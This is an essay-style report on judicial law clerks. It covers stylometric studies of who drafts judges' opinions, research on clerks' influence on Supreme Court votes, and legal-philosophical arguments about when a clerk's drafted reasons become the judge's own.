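All of these studies lack reliable information about who wrote what. Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012), in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, got it from Easterbrook, who lets each clerk draft a single opinion. They collected the opinions published under his name from 1984 to 2010 and ranked them by how much the writing differed from his usual style. He told them in confidence which ones clerks had drafted only after they had finished the ranking. With help from former clerks, they identified 32 of the 38 clerk-drafted opinions they expected to find after 1990.

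To test whether their methods could detect any other writer at all, the researchers also added to each year's batch one opinion by another judge of the same court, chosen at random, for a total of 26. These opinions dealt with the same mix of cases, and the researchers knew which ones they were.

They used four measures of oddity. One counts rare words, defined as words that appear in more than five opinions but no more than 100 times in the whole collection. The lower limit removes most words that are specific to a single case, such as "foal". Rare words made up 4.85% of all the text.

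A 4,000-word opinion should therefore contain about 4,000 × 0.0485 = 194 rare words. The researchers modelled variation around this average with the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of scattered events. They flagged an opinion as suspicious when the probability of a count at least as high as the one they found was below 5%. A 4,000-word opinion with 220 rare words would be flagged, because a count of 220 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

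The test flagged 8 of the 26 outsiders' opinions (31%) and 63 of the 1,630 published under Easterbrook's name (just under 4%). Yet only 8 of the 71 flagged opinions were by outsiders. Anyone who concluded that Easterbrook hadn't written a flagged opinion would usually be wrong, because his opinions so outnumbered the others that even a small error rate produced many false alarms. A few of the 63 may have been clerks' drafts, which would make the test a little better than it looks. The same problem arises when searching for a few ghostwritten texts in a large collection.

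The function-word measure used the same 63 words as before. For each word, the researchers took its share of the opinion, x, and measured the distance from its average share across all opinions, μ, in units of its usual spread, σ. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, the score is

−½ × sum of [(x − μ) ÷ σ]²

so the lowest scores belong to the strangest opinions. This measure ranked the outsiders' opinions as more suspicious than random ordering did in about 95% of 10,000 simulations.

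Punctuation was also good at distinguishing the outsider's opinion. The researchers compared the counts of commas, semicolons and other marks in each opinion with the expected counts, using a chi-squared calculation like the one behind V. In half of the 26 years, the outsider's opinion was in the most unusual tenth.

The remaining measure came from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables along which a set of texts differs most. The variables were the frequencies of the 100 most common words. The combination that captured the most variation, 22%, only reflected gradual change in all the judges' writing over time. The next captured 9% and clearly separated Easterbrook from his colleagues, so the researchers used it.

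The four measures often picked out different opinions, which was a reason to combine them. The researchers did this by regression, choosing the weights that best separated outsiders from Easterbrook and averaging over 20 random selections of outsiders:

score = 0.00501 + 0.03539 × punctuation − 0.04592 × component + 0.02992 × function words + 0.00889 × rare words

The rare-word term is 1 if that test flags the opinion and 0 if it does not. The other terms are the opinion's percentile ranks on each measure. The component has a minus sign because Easterbrook's own opinions tend to have high values on it. With the ranks written as fractions between 0 and 1, even the strangest possible opinion scores only about 0.08, although in principle a score near 1 would mark an outsider. The formula can rank opinions by suspicion, but it can't establish that an outsider wrote any of them.

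The researchers then tested the method on a new set of outsiders' opinions. These ranked on average at about the 26th percentile of suspicion, where 0 is the most suspect and guessing would average 50. In 8 of the 26 years, the outsider's opinion ranked as the most suspect. The clerks' drafts ranked on average at about the 45th percentile, which is barely better than guessing and statistically significant only at the 90% level, a weak standard.

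Perhaps the formula did poorly because the researchers had built it to detect other judges. To test this, they recalculated the weights using the known clerk drafts from terms that began in even-numbered years, then applied the new formula to terms that began in odd-numbered years. The average rank of the clerks' drafts in those terms moved from the 45th percentile to the 40th, which was not a significant improvement. With so few drafts to learn from, a modest gain would have been hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that by the time Easterbrook published the clerks' drafts, they read very much like his own work.

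Opinions drafted by Easterbrook's clerks might read like his own because the clerks had spent months learning how he wrote, and because he reviewed and edited their drafts. Bodwin and colleagues saw only the published versions, so they could not tell how much each of these contributed. They expected clerks to be easier to detect in chambers where the judge takes less care over opinions, which seems likely, but no other judge has provided the information needed to check. They also wondered whether clerks who had learned to write like Easterbrook had learned to think like him, but their data contain no evidence on this.

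### Unsigned opinions

More recently, researchers have studied opinions that no justice signs. Courts call these "per curiam", meaning "by the court". They originally used them mostly for easy, unanimous cases, but now also use them for some very controversial ones. Li, Azar and colleagues (2013), in *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques to Determine Authorship in Unsigned Judicial Opinions*, objected that when an opinion is unsigned, nobody has to answer for its reasoning. Thomas Jefferson also criticized anonymous opinions, calling them "certainly convenient for the lazy, the modest, and the incompetent."

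Li and colleagues trained their software on signed opinions to find words and phrases typical of each justice. In tests on cases whose author was known, it identified the right one more than 75% of the time. They also found that a justice's writing was more consistent within a year than between years, as one would expect if the annual change of clerks affected the writing.

Avraham, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, raised the accuracy to 91%. They took an existing language model trained on legal documents and trained it further on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices from 1994 to 2024. For the four newest justices, they added opinions the justices had written as lower-court judges.

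Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025) reports the model's results on famous cases. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled that year's presidential election, the model attributed the account of the facts to Rehnquist with near certainty and gave Kennedy a 70% chance of having written the legal analysis. It gave O'Connor, whom many observers had suspected, a 1% chance. For *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), which kept Donald Trump on the primary ballot in Colorado, it attributed the opinion to Samuel Alito with 90% confidence, although observers had mostly suggested Roberts or Brett Kavanaugh.

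According to an old rumour about the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act, Roberts wrote what became the joint dissent before he changed sides and voted to uphold the law. The model instead attributed four of the dissent's five parts to Alito and Scalia together and the other to Kennedy.

These are interesting leads, but the 91% comes from signed opinions, where one chambers controlled the text. Several chambers may have contributed to an unsigned opinion in a hurried and contentious case, and a model that must choose one of 17 names may be less reliable there than its test results suggest. Nextgov's *Robots Could Make the Supreme Court More Transparent* (2016) also remarked that the writer identified by Li's earlier program is often one of the justice's clerks. The output "Alito" therefore means that the text resembles others published under Alito's name.

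Avraham hopes that exposure will lead the Court to issue fewer unsigned opinions, but he worries that justices could use AI to disguise their style. This could also happen unintentionally, because anyone who asks a chatbot to polish a draft may remove some of the writing habits that all these methods depend on.

### What style leaves open

A low V score may mean that the judge writes alone, edits closely or hires good mimics, and Rosenthal and Yoon call these possibilities "observationally equivalent". One of Brennan's early clerks recalled that Brennan let him and his fellow clerk, Richard Posner, draft opinions all year because they could imitate the justice's voice.

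A high score is just as ambiguous, since some people write unevenly without help, and a judge's style may change with the subject or audience. These uncertainties matter more when the answer has consequences, as when a losing party used stylometry to challenge an arbitration award.

Even a perfect method would identify only who chose the words. In the example of the tenant whose landlord served notice two days late, the clerk found the legal ground for the ruling. If the judge had then rewritten the whole draft, the function words would identify the judge, though the reasoning came from the clerk. The reverse would happen if a judge explained an argument step by step and asked a clerk to write it up.

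Rosenthal and Yoon retell a story from Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's book about the Court. Someone told Marshall that his view of the right to privacy conflicted with one of his earlier opinions. He allegedly replied, "That's not my opinion," and attributed it to a clerk from the previous term. A program that assigned the earlier opinion to Marshall would have been scored correct in any of the attribution tests.

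## Whether clerks change outcomes or legal grounds

A clerk who writes every word of an opinion may have no effect on who wins, because the judge has usually voted before the drafting starts. The clerk may still choose the legal ground for the result and the wording that later courts will apply. In the tenant's case, the clerk found after the ruling that the notice was two days late, and so supplied the ground without affecting the outcome. If the clerk then had to state the rule, either "a late notice is void" or "a notice more than a day late is void" would decide the case for this tenant. But another tenant, whose notice came exactly one day late, would win only under the first wording.

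Judges are also likely to supervise the result more closely than the grounds or wording. The vote is a single choice that the judge makes in person, but the grounds and wording involve dozens of smaller choices, many of which the clerk faces first. A busy judge could accept most of these without close review.

### The dispute of 1957 and 1958

In July 1957 *U.S. News & World Report* drew attention to Supreme Court clerks with an article called "The Bright Young Men Behind the Bench". That October a newspaper quoted former clerks who denied having any important influence, according to *The Lowest Form of Animal Life?* (Garrow, 1999), a history of what clerks have disclosed about the Court. William Rehnquist, then a lawyer in Phoenix, had clerked for Justice Robert Jackson a few years earlier. He publicly disagreed with them in a December essay in *U.S. News*, "Who Writes Decisions of the Supreme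 Court?"

Rehnquist's complaint about clerks was mainly about petitions for certiorari, in which losing parties ask the Court to hear their cases. Clerks summarised these petitions and recommended which to accept. Rehnquist thought the clerks as a group were to the left of both the country and the Court, and might slant their summaries without realising it. A justice misled in this way would still cast the vote, but might never learn what the case was really about. Rehnquist did not accuse clerks of controlling the justices' votes in decided cases. He dismissed the idea of the clerk as a "legal Rasputin" because he thought no eminent lawyer would knowingly give up his views on the word of a recent graduate.

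William Rogers, another former clerk, replied in *U.S. News* in February 1958 under the headline "Clerks' Work is 'Not Decisive of Ultimate Result'". The same issue carried a second article by Rehnquist, under a headline to the effect that clerks might "influence" some actions. Both headlines could be true, since clerks could affect which cases the Court heard without changing the results. Alexander Bickel, who had clerked for Felix Frankfurter while Rehnquist was at the Court, answered in April with *The Court* (1958) in the New York Times Magazine. He began by comparing suspicion of clerks to the suspicion Americans had always felt towards presidents' confidential advisers.

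The argument continued for decades. Sheldon (1981), in *Law Clerking with a State Supreme Court*, wrote that neither side had convincingly quieted the other. In 1998 Edward Lazarus, a former Blackmun clerk, made a similar complaint about conservative clerks. Christianity Today's *Disorder in the Court?* notes that Lazarus accused them of exploiting their position, whereas Rehnquist had alleged only unconscious bias.

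Clerks can influence the choice of cases more now than they could in 1957. According to the A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* (2022), the Court receives between 7,000 and 8,000 petitions a year and hears about 80 cases. Most justices share a pool, in which one clerk's summary of a petition goes to several chambers, so a slanted summary could mislead several justices at once. Rehnquist, still worried about this as chief justice, complained in a 1996 memo that clerks were not respecting the random assignment of petitions, which was meant to keep politically charged cases from going regularly to clerks with a stake in them.

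It is hard to tell how often a clerk's recommendation changes the outcome. The Court turns down about 99% of petitions, so a justice who follows a clerk's advice to reject one would usually have rejected it anyway. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd criticised earlier research for not accounting for what a justice would have done without the clerk.

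### Like-minded clerks

The same problem arises with votes. Justices tend to hire clerks who agree with them, so a conservative justice would vote conservatively and employ conservative clerks even if the clerks had no influence.

Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, tried to separate clerks' influence on justices from justices' tendency to hire like-minded clerks. They mailed a survey to about 1,000 former clerks, asking which party had been closer to their own views during the clerkship. Of the 532 who named a party, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. They estimated the politics of the other clerks from details such as their sex, their law school and the justice who hired them. A typical clerk had a 51% chance of being a Republican under the most conservative justices and a 12% chance under the most liberal.

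They then examined the justices' votes from 1953 to 2005, controlling for a score of each justice's ideology at the time of appointment. For a justice in the middle of the scale, replacing an all-Republican group of clerks with an all-Democratic one raised the predicted chance of a liberal vote from 39% to 52%. Moving the justice's own ideology from one end of the scale to the other raised that chance from 34% to 62%.

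That makes the clerks almost half as important as the justice, which is hard to believe. A score fixed at appointment cannot capture later changes in a justice's views. A justice who drifts to the left will vote more liberally and also hire more liberal clerks, so the clerks will appear to have caused the votes. Peppers and Zorn recognised this problem and tried other controls. When they gave each justice a separate baseline, the effect fell by about half, to roughly six percentage points. But a fixed baseline does not account for drift either. They also warned that their results did not support any particular explanation of how clerks influenced votes.

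### Using the hiring calendar

In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) dealt with drift better by measuring clerks' politics from their donations to political candidates. Their scale places candidates close together if they share many donors, then places donors according to the candidates they support. One unit is the standard deviation of American donors' scores, a measure of how widely those scores spread. Of the 1,599 clerks who served in the terms from 1960 to 2009, 72% had donated at some point. The average clerk scored −0.50, slightly to the right of Bill Clinton at −0.68.

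The method depends on the fact that justices choose their clerks well in advance. A justice whose clerks start in July 2015 will probably have hired them in 2014. If the justice's views shift unexpectedly after that, it is too late to choose different clerks for the term. Bonica and colleagues therefore compared each justice's votes in one term with the same justice's votes in the term before:

change in conservative vote share = β × change in clerks' average score + adjustments + chance

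The adjustments remove both changes that affected the whole Court in a given term and any steady drift in the individual justice. Across 404 of these comparisons, the effect of the clerks (β) was 0.010, which means that when a justice's clerks were one unit more conservative, the justice's share of conservative votes rose by one percentage point.

On average, a justice's most liberal and most conservative groups of clerks were 1.96 units apart, and justices voted conservatively 46.8% of the time. The difference between the two groups is therefore

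1.96 × 0.010 ÷ 0.468 ≈ 0.04

or about 4% more conservative votes. That is two percentage points, or three votes a term for a justice who casts 150. Peppers and Zorn's estimates were several times larger. The two studies compare different ranges of clerks, but much of the gap probably comes from the better control for drift. Bonica and colleagues' own estimate was 1.7 points per unit when they simply compared different years within a justice's career, and fell to 1.0 when they used the hiring calendar.

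The average combines cases with very different effects. The table gives the percentage-point change in conservative vote share when the clerks are one unit more conservative.

| Type of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Legally major, according to experts | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
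| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

Bonica and colleagues estimated that justices cast 17% more conservative votes in front-page cases when they had their most conservative clerks than when they had their most liberal ones. The difference was 22% in legally major cases and 12% in cases where the justices were more evenly divided. By subject, the effect was largest in First Amendment and civil rights cases.

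They used this pattern to distinguish two ways clerks might affect votes. If justices simply left decisions to their clerks, the effect should be greatest in minor cases that bored the justice. If clerks persuaded justices, it should be greatest in close and important cases, where the justice may be unsure and the clerk cares most. The results fit persuasion much better. Justices whose clerks wrote the first drafts seemed slightly more open to influence on their votes, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

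The evidence for persuasion is good but not conclusive. Donations reveal a clerk's party politics, but many minor cases have no obvious party side, so these figures would miss a clerk who settled a tax case on a mistaken view of precedent. The votes also don't show whether a clerk used a frank argument or a slanted memo, so Rehnquist's worry about unconscious bias could apply to major cases as well.

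Another doubt about the method is that justices' own views might already have been shifting when they chose their clerks. When Bonica and colleagues surveyed former clerks, the 62 who gave hiring information had received their offers an average of only ten months before starting, so many justices had chosen their clerks during the previous term. The estimate was the same but less certain when limited to cases argued from January onwards, by which time the next year's clerks had usually been hired. More reassuringly, a justice's votes had no detectable relationship with the politics of the clerks who served in the two terms before or the two terms after.

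Very few clerks had donated before their clerkships, so the scores mostly reflect later donations, by which time a year at the Court might have changed the clerks' politics. Counting only donations within five years of the clerkship made the estimate slightly larger. Bonica and colleagues also predicted each clerk's politics from law school, previous judge and sex, which were all fixed before the clerk arrived. The estimated effect was then 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is compatible with no effect or a much larger one. The main estimate is probably too low because 28% of clerks are missing. In one simulation, the true effect was about twice as large.

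*The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court* (2020) offers indirect evidence that clerks persuade justices. In forty years of votes, lawyers who had once clerked for a justice were 16% more likely to win that justice's vote than otherwise identical lawyers who had never clerked. They also did better than lawyers who had clerked for a different justice, so the advantage seems to come from knowing how a particular justice thinks. Current clerks have the same knowledge and see the justice every day.

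All these figures come from the Supreme Court, where justices hear relatively few cases. On an appeals court whose judges may spend five minutes on a routine draft, clerks and staff attorneys could have more influence in minor cases than in major ones.

### Grounds and wording

There is much less evidence about whether clerks change legal grounds, although Peppers and Zorn thought clerks were more likely to influence the content of opinions than votes. Researchers can classify votes as liberal or conservative, but they have no similar scale for the choice between a jurisdictional ground and a constitutional one. To tell whether a clerk changed the ground, they would also need to know what the justice told the clerk before drafting began.

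Peppers's claim that the clerk often picks the legal grounds for a result already chosen is a judgment about how chambers work, and no count of cases supports it. Clerks certainly have the opportunity. Peppers and Zorn list the duties that 19 justices of the mid- and late twentieth century gave their clerks, and 12 of those justices regularly had them draft opinions. Much of the other evidence comes from Ward and Weiden's questionnaires and interviews. In a passage that Dane quotes, they worried that clerks make "structural, stylistic, and even substantive choices as they write". But even an honest former clerk may not know whether the justice had already thought of the same ground.

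Archives and memoirs provide more specific examples. Louis Lusky, a clerk to Justice Harlan Stone, drafted what became the most famous footnote in American constitutional law, and Garrow reports that Stone adopted it almost unchanged. The case, *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), upheld a federal ban on shipping a milk substitute. The footnote suggested that courts might look harder at laws that restrict the political process or target minorities. It didn't affect the outcome of the case, but later judges used it to justify striking down many other laws. The evidence for Lusky's part is his own letter to Stone's biographer, written 14 years after the decision.

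At the other extreme, Roderick Hills said he wrote a 1957 opinion for Justice Stanley Reed by himself, in what was "probably the least significant case decided that term." William Coleman, a clerk to Frankfurter, said he drafted opinions with the justice's suggestions and discussed the results with him. Coleman said none of the opinions was really his own, because "They all expressed his [Frankfurter's] views." These accounts suggest that the amount a clerk writes is a poor guide to how much the clerk changes the law.

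Drafts and memoranda can be better evidence than memories, especially when they record both a proposal and the justice's response, as Blackmun's papers do for the viability line in *Roe*. Often, though, a file contains only the clerk's side. For example, according to Legal Affairs (2005), George Frampton urged Blackmun to make explicit in *Doe v. Bolton* something the draft only assumed. Stylometry can at best identify who chose the words, so it cannot show how the justice responded.

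Clerks may have the most influence, with the least supervision, over an opinion's wording. According to the A-Mark Foundation, Michael Dorf, a law professor who clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy, told USA Today in 1998 that clerks had a negligible effect on the broad development of the law. But he added that lower courts sometimes decide a case by interpreting a phrase that a clerk wrote. The clerk's choice of words can then determine who wins a later case between other parties.

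### Do judges decide and clerks only explain?

Clerks seem to alter a justice's overall voting record only slightly, so this common defence of the practice is nearly right about most votes. A justice who listens to staff has not given up the decision, and one scholar told The New York Times that clerks' influence was not very different from that of graduate students on professors, or congressional aides on members of Congress. But clerks' effect is concentrated in close and important cases, and in a 5–4 case a single changed vote can change the result.

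The word "only" is harder to defend, because explaining a decision includes choosing its legal ground and stating a rule for later cases. Sometimes the explanation also changes the decision. In *Sanders v. United States* (1963), Richard Posner, then a clerk to Justice William Brennan, apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the wrong side. Bonica and colleagues recount that Brennan and other justices found the draft so convincing that they changed their votes.

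Eugene Nickerson had the opposite experience in *Girouard v. United States* (1946), a case about whether a man who refused to bear arms could become a citizen. He thought Stone, by then chief justice, was wrong and apparently tried to change his mind. He failed but still wrote parts of Stone's dissent.

Nickerson had no effect on the vote, while Posner reversed several votes. Posner's draft may still have been the more faithful explanation, because its arguments had persuaded the justices.

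## What makes a clerk's draft the judge's own reasons

Posner's draft in *Sanders* changed the justices' votes, so its reasoning became theirs in about as strong a sense as anyone could ask. Most clerks' drafts come after the vote and don't change it. The reasons in such a draft become the judge's own only if the judge adopts them, and lawyers disagree about what adoption requires. Their answers fall roughly into four tests, though the grouping and labels are this report's own and not an established classification.

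### Four tests of adoption

- Authority: the person who holds the office signed the opinion.
- Review: the judge read the reasons, understood them and agreed with them.
- Control: the judge fixed the grounds before the clerk began to write.
- Dependence: the judge would have decided the case differently if the reasons had failed.

Suppose a shop owner sues a builder over a leaking roof. The judge votes to dismiss the claim because the owner sued after the legal deadline, and asks a clerk to write the opinion. The clerk finds that the owner may have sued in time, because the leak stayed hidden for years and the time limit may have started to run only when the owner discovered it. But the building contract has a clause in which the owner gave up all claims about the roof after the first year. So the clerk writes that the contract bars the claim, and the judge signs the opinion.

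If the judge signs after a glance at the last page, the opinion passes only the authority test. If she reads the draft carefully, checks the clause and agrees, it also passes the review test. Her decision still doesn't depend on the clause, because she would dismiss the claim as late if the clause were void. Prompted by the draft, she may instead reconsider the case and conclude that the owner sued in time and that only the clause supports the dismissal. She would then rule for the owner if the clause failed, so her decision depends on the stated reason, even though the clerk found it.

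| How the judge signed | Authority | Review | Control | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a glance | Yes | No | No | No |
| After careful reading | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| After reconsidering the case | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The judge's authority is enough for most official purposes. The owner has lost, and later courts can cite the opinion. But a judge who never opened the file could have the same authority, so authority alone doesn't explain why people care whether the reasons are the judge's own.

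The judge fails the control test in every row, including the one where the judge thought hardest, so control is a poor requirement by itself. Judges take many of their arguments from the lawyers in the case, and nobody thinks this stops the arguments from becoming the judge's own. A judge can also pass the control test without much thought, by telling the clerk to dismiss the claim as late and then signing whatever comes back. Control is more useful as a safeguard alongside review, which is roughly how the CCJE uses it.

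Dependence matters most to people who want to predict the judge's next decision. Another owner might sue just as late over a hidden leak, but under a contract without that clause. Her lawyer reads the opinion and thinks she has a good chance. If the judge signed the first opinion after reading it carefully, the judge believes every word of it and will still dismiss the new claim.

Dependence is hard to apply as a test when a judge has two good reasons. If she thinks the claim is both late and barred by the contract, she would reject it for either reason, so her decision depends on neither alone, even if she writes the opinion herself. One could ask instead whether the stated reason would have been enough for her without the other. But a judge who agrees with the clerk after careful reading also passes that test, so there is then little difference between dependence and review.

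The judge may also not know why she decided as she did. The legal realists, American scholars who doubted that legal rules explained how judges decided, complained that judges did not understand their own decisions and urged them to be more introspective. Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, argued against too much introspection. On his account, judges who believe that rules bind them tend to act as if they were bound, and introspection might leave them less restrained.

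### Why a judge's ghostwriter is more troubling than a senator's

Dane tries to explain the unease about clerks by comparing them with staff elsewhere in government. The comparison weakens a common explanation, that nobody appointed the clerk. Justice Thurgood Marshall used to remind his clerks that he was the one President Johnson had nominated and the Senate had confirmed. But the Constitution vests executive power in the president in much the same words as it vests judicial power in the courts. The executive branch has about four million employees, of whom the Senate confirms about 1,600, and nobody thinks the president should do their work.

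Dane answers that "the President", in that clause, is shorthand for an organisation with one person at its head. The Australian constitution similarly vests executive power in the Queen, who in practice exercised almost none of it. A judge's title doesn't stand for an organisation in this way. Members of Congress are a harder comparison because, like judges, they hold specific powers in their own right, yet they openly leave the drafting of statutes to staff.

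Dane gives two explanations for this difference, which are most convincing together: judges have the same training as their clerks, and courts exercise reason where legislatures exercise will. A statute gives effect to a choice, and a specialist can put a choice into words without having made it. An opinion sets out reasoning, so whoever writes it may have done part of the job the judge was trained to do. Dane also worries that when many clerks draft for one judge over many years, the judge's opinions no longer reflect a single reasoning mind.

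Dane concedes that the contrast between will and reason is too neat, so he concludes only that how to judge clerks' drafting probably depends on how judge and clerk actually divide the work and on where judicial reasoning resides. He places that reasoning somewhere between the bare result and the full text of the opinion, but does not say where. In the roof case, a careless signature does limited harm if the reasoning resides in the result, because the judge did think about whether to dismiss the claim. If the reasoning resides in the opinion, the court has published reasoning that the judge never did.

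Dane finds closer comparisons in ghostwriting outside government. Few people mind when a chief executive gives a speech written by an employee. Ghostwritten celebrity memoirs are a little more awkward. Dane quotes the critic Joe Queenan, who enjoyed the easygoing style of the broadcaster Tim Russert's memoir until he learned that its co-writer had also worked on the car executive Lee Iacocca's. Queenan then wondered whose sentiments he had been reading.

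Ghostwritten scholarship is the most serious case. Lisa Lerman, whom Dane cites, compared law professors' use of their research assistants' prose to plagiarism, even when the assistants consent. She objected that the professors delegate their thinking, deceive readers and teach their assistants to deceive. Critics think ghostwriting is dangerous in medical research too, even though the experiment matters more than the prose there.

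Dane finds that neither ghostwritten speeches nor ghostwritten scholarship is quite like judicial opinions, though he admits that the charge of delegated thinking comes uncomfortably close to fitting them. The charge of deception seems weaker, at least for lawyers, who know that clerks draft opinions, but it has more force for a losing party who doesn't. The comparison with ghostwritten medical papers is also less reassuring than it looks, because those papers report experiments that other scientists can repeat, while a judge's reasoning exists only in the opinion, so readers can't check the opinion against it.

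*How Should a Judge Be* (2016) defends the judge who manages chambers like a chief executive, building on an article in which Mitu Gulati and Richard Posner described three models of how judges use their staff. A judge can run an office well this way, but has to check a clerk's draft more closely than an executive checks a speech, because a judicial opinion can bind people in later disputes.

### One mind across a career

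Lawyers read a judge's opinions as the work of one mind, as the justices did when they argued in *Hobby Lobby* about what Brennan had believed. Dane's larger example is the long debate over whether the Bill of Rights, which originally restricted only the federal government, also binds the states. Justice Hugo Black argued that all of it binds them. Justices Felix Frankfurter and John Harlan would have applied only the rights essential to any free society. The Court eventually took a middle course, applying most of the rights one by one but each in full. Dane thinks the present law would be much harder to understand without this history of named judges answering one another.

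Dane borrows from literary theory to explain what a name on an opinion does. Michel Foucault argued that an author's name groups texts together and prompts readers to use one to explain another. Merilee Karr, writing about the theory that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays, described how readers build an image of an author, which she called an "icon", from all the author's known works and then use it to interpret each one. Karr argued that a change of author would alter the meaning of the plays even for readers who don't care what the author intended. Dane adds that the change would be greater still if a different ghostwriter had written each play.

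A judge with new clerks every year is in a similar situation. Yet Dane relies on the convention that courts don't look behind an opinion, and doubts that clerks' drafting should change how lawyers use judges' names. The Shakespeare comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because there the icon changes even though the reader never looks into the author's private thoughts.

A reply to Dane, *law clerks and jurisprudence* (2020), suggests that the judge's name signals that the opinion is part of a larger project, in which the judge develops a vision of the law that is fairly consistent across subjects and over time. A judge could continue such a project without writing much of it, by checking each draft against earlier opinions and sending back whatever doesn't fit. Easterbrook's editing made his clerks' drafts very hard to tell from his own, which shows that a judge can at least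 maintain a consistent style this way. A consistent view of the law is much harder to maintain, and Marshall failed to maintain one if he really did dismiss an earlier opinion as some clerk's work.

Dane thinks signed opinions are worth their costs because they let a court speak in several voices. He does not want to solve the problem by abolishing signatures, although one reader took his essay as support for doing so.

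### The court's reasons, whatever anyone thought

The convention against looking behind an opinion also supports a different answer, in which the judge's private thoughts don't matter. On this view, the opinion states the court's public reasons, and the court makes them its own by publishing them through the proper procedure.

Adrian Vermeule examined the convention in "Judicial History" (1999), on which Dane relies. Courts often consult committee reports and other records of how a legislature made a statute, though judges argue about how much these should count. They do not interpret an opinion by consulting its "judicial history", meaning the deliberations within a judge's chambers or among the judges, or by asking what the judge who wrote it privately intended. Vermeule gives several arguments for the convention and thinks that together they make a good case for it.

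Part of the explanation might be that courts have little judicial history to consult. Judges' papers open years later, if at all, on terms the judges choose, and occasional leaks don't provide a reliable record. Dane doubts that this is the whole explanation. If judges thought they ought to use such records to interpret opinions, they would probably produce them promptly. That would also change how judges and clerks work together, because a clerk who expected later courts to study a memorandum might write it less frankly.

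Under this convention, a court applying *Roe* should not have used Randall Bezanson's memorandum to Blackmun to interpret the opinion. In the roof case, later courts would apply the ruling on the contract clause, and the judge's original view of the deadline would have no legal weight. Paul Kahn and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, whom Dane quotes in a footnote, take the same approach to clerks: "Authorship is not the act of drafting, but a social practice of accountability." In their view, a clerk who writes every word of an opinion is still not its author.

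The institutional view is a good account of what an opinion means and who must answer for it, but it doesn't settle how carefully the judge should have read the draft. A contract binds people who sign it without reading it, even though signing may have been foolish. The view needs some further duty to distinguish a judge who studied the draft from one who glanced at it.

Accountability is also fairly weak for American federal judges, who serve for life. Krotoszynski (2022) contrasts them with politicians, who may break campaign promises but have at least won an election. He follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in tying the legitimacy of a constitutional court's judgment to the quality and sincerity of its reasons. If that is right, it does matter whether the judge believes the reasons in the opinion.

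### Believing words that someone else wrote

David Shapiro's "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987) argues that judges have a duty to be honest. Fallon's "A Theory of Judicial Candor" (2017) says that almost no one would argue against candor, though perhaps more people would than one might expect. Some critics have argued that judges must occasionally dissemble to keep the public's confidence, to secure obedience to an unpopular ruling or to hold a majority together.

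Shapiro's own version of the duty was fairly narrow. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, quotes him as saying that a problem arises only when a judge "writes or supports" a statement that the judge doesn't believe. Because the duty covers statements a judge "supports," a judge who signs a clerk's sentence is under the same duty as one who composed it.

Schwartzman builds a fuller argument. Courts can use force against people who never agreed to be there, and therefore owe them reasons that they could in principle understand and accept. Litigants do seem to want reasons. Ruth Bader Ginsburg reported that her appeals court offered an immediate decision to parties who would give up an opinion, and that in nearly five years nobody had accepted. Since judges make mistakes, the reasons must also be public so that others can test them. And a judge has no way of offering reasons that are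 certain to be sufficient, only reasons that he or she believes are. Schwartzman concludes that a court decides legitimately only if the judge

1. believes that the reason given is sufficient to justify the decision,
2. makes that reason known to the people whom the decision governs, and
3. asserts only reasons that he or she believes are sufficient.

The last condition prevents a judge from burying one honest reason among several insincere ones.

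The philosopher Martin Golding had already objected that a judge's private belief is irrelevant, because whether a decision is justifiable depends on the quality of the reasoning in the opinion. Schwartzman accepts that an insincere judge may give a good reason and a sincere one a bad reason. But he thinks judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they believe in them. He adds that when judges give insincere reasons, the public debates those reasons instead of scrutinizing the actual grounds for the decision.

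Clerks weaken Schwartzman's point about likelihood. If the clerk believes the argument and knows the subject well, someone competent has vetted it, even if the judge has not. His point about scrutiny is stronger, but his principle doesn't fully secure that scrutiny. When the judge in the roof case signs after careful reading, she meets all three conditions, because she believes that the contract clause is sufficient and says so. Yet her view of the deadline, which produced her vote, never appears in print, so nobody gets the chance to show that it was wrong. The argument for sincerity tends to support requiring that the judge's vote depend on the published reasons, but under the principle she has to do little more than review them.

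Schwartzman would not require her to mention the deadline. He separates sincerity from candor, which concerns how much a speaker discloses, and illustrates the difference with a story about Saint Athanasius. When pursuers who didn't recognise him asked where Athanasius was, he replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. He said nothing he believed false, but he deliberately misled them, which Shapiro's kind of candor forbids. A more demanding kind would have judges disclose everything they think relevant. Schwartzman considers such disclosure praiseworthy at most, and sometimes merely rude.

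So the judge in the roof case is sincere, but whether she is candid depends on what her readers expect. Readers who take an opinion as a public justification will not be misled, but she probably knows that others take it as a report of how she reached her decision, and they will be.

A judge's reasons can be her own even if she didn't choose the words. Schwartzman defines a sincere speaker as one who intends to say something and believes it. A judge can meet both conditions with a clerk's sentence, just as a witness can sincerely sign a statement that a lawyer typed up.

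The judge who only glances at the draft is harder to classify. She is not being sincere, but "lying" seems too strong a word. Schwartzman treats a slip of the tongue as neither sincere nor insincere, because the speaker did not intend to say it. That might excuse one stray sentence in a long draft, but hardly a whole opinion, since the judge knows she is asserting something and hasn't found out whether she believes it.

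Fallon distinguishes minimal obligations of candor, which a judge is seriously at fault for breaching, from ideals that even the best judges do not fully meet. Under this distinction, one could reasonably treat reading and believing the opinion as an obligation, and disclosing the abandoned ground as part of the ideal.

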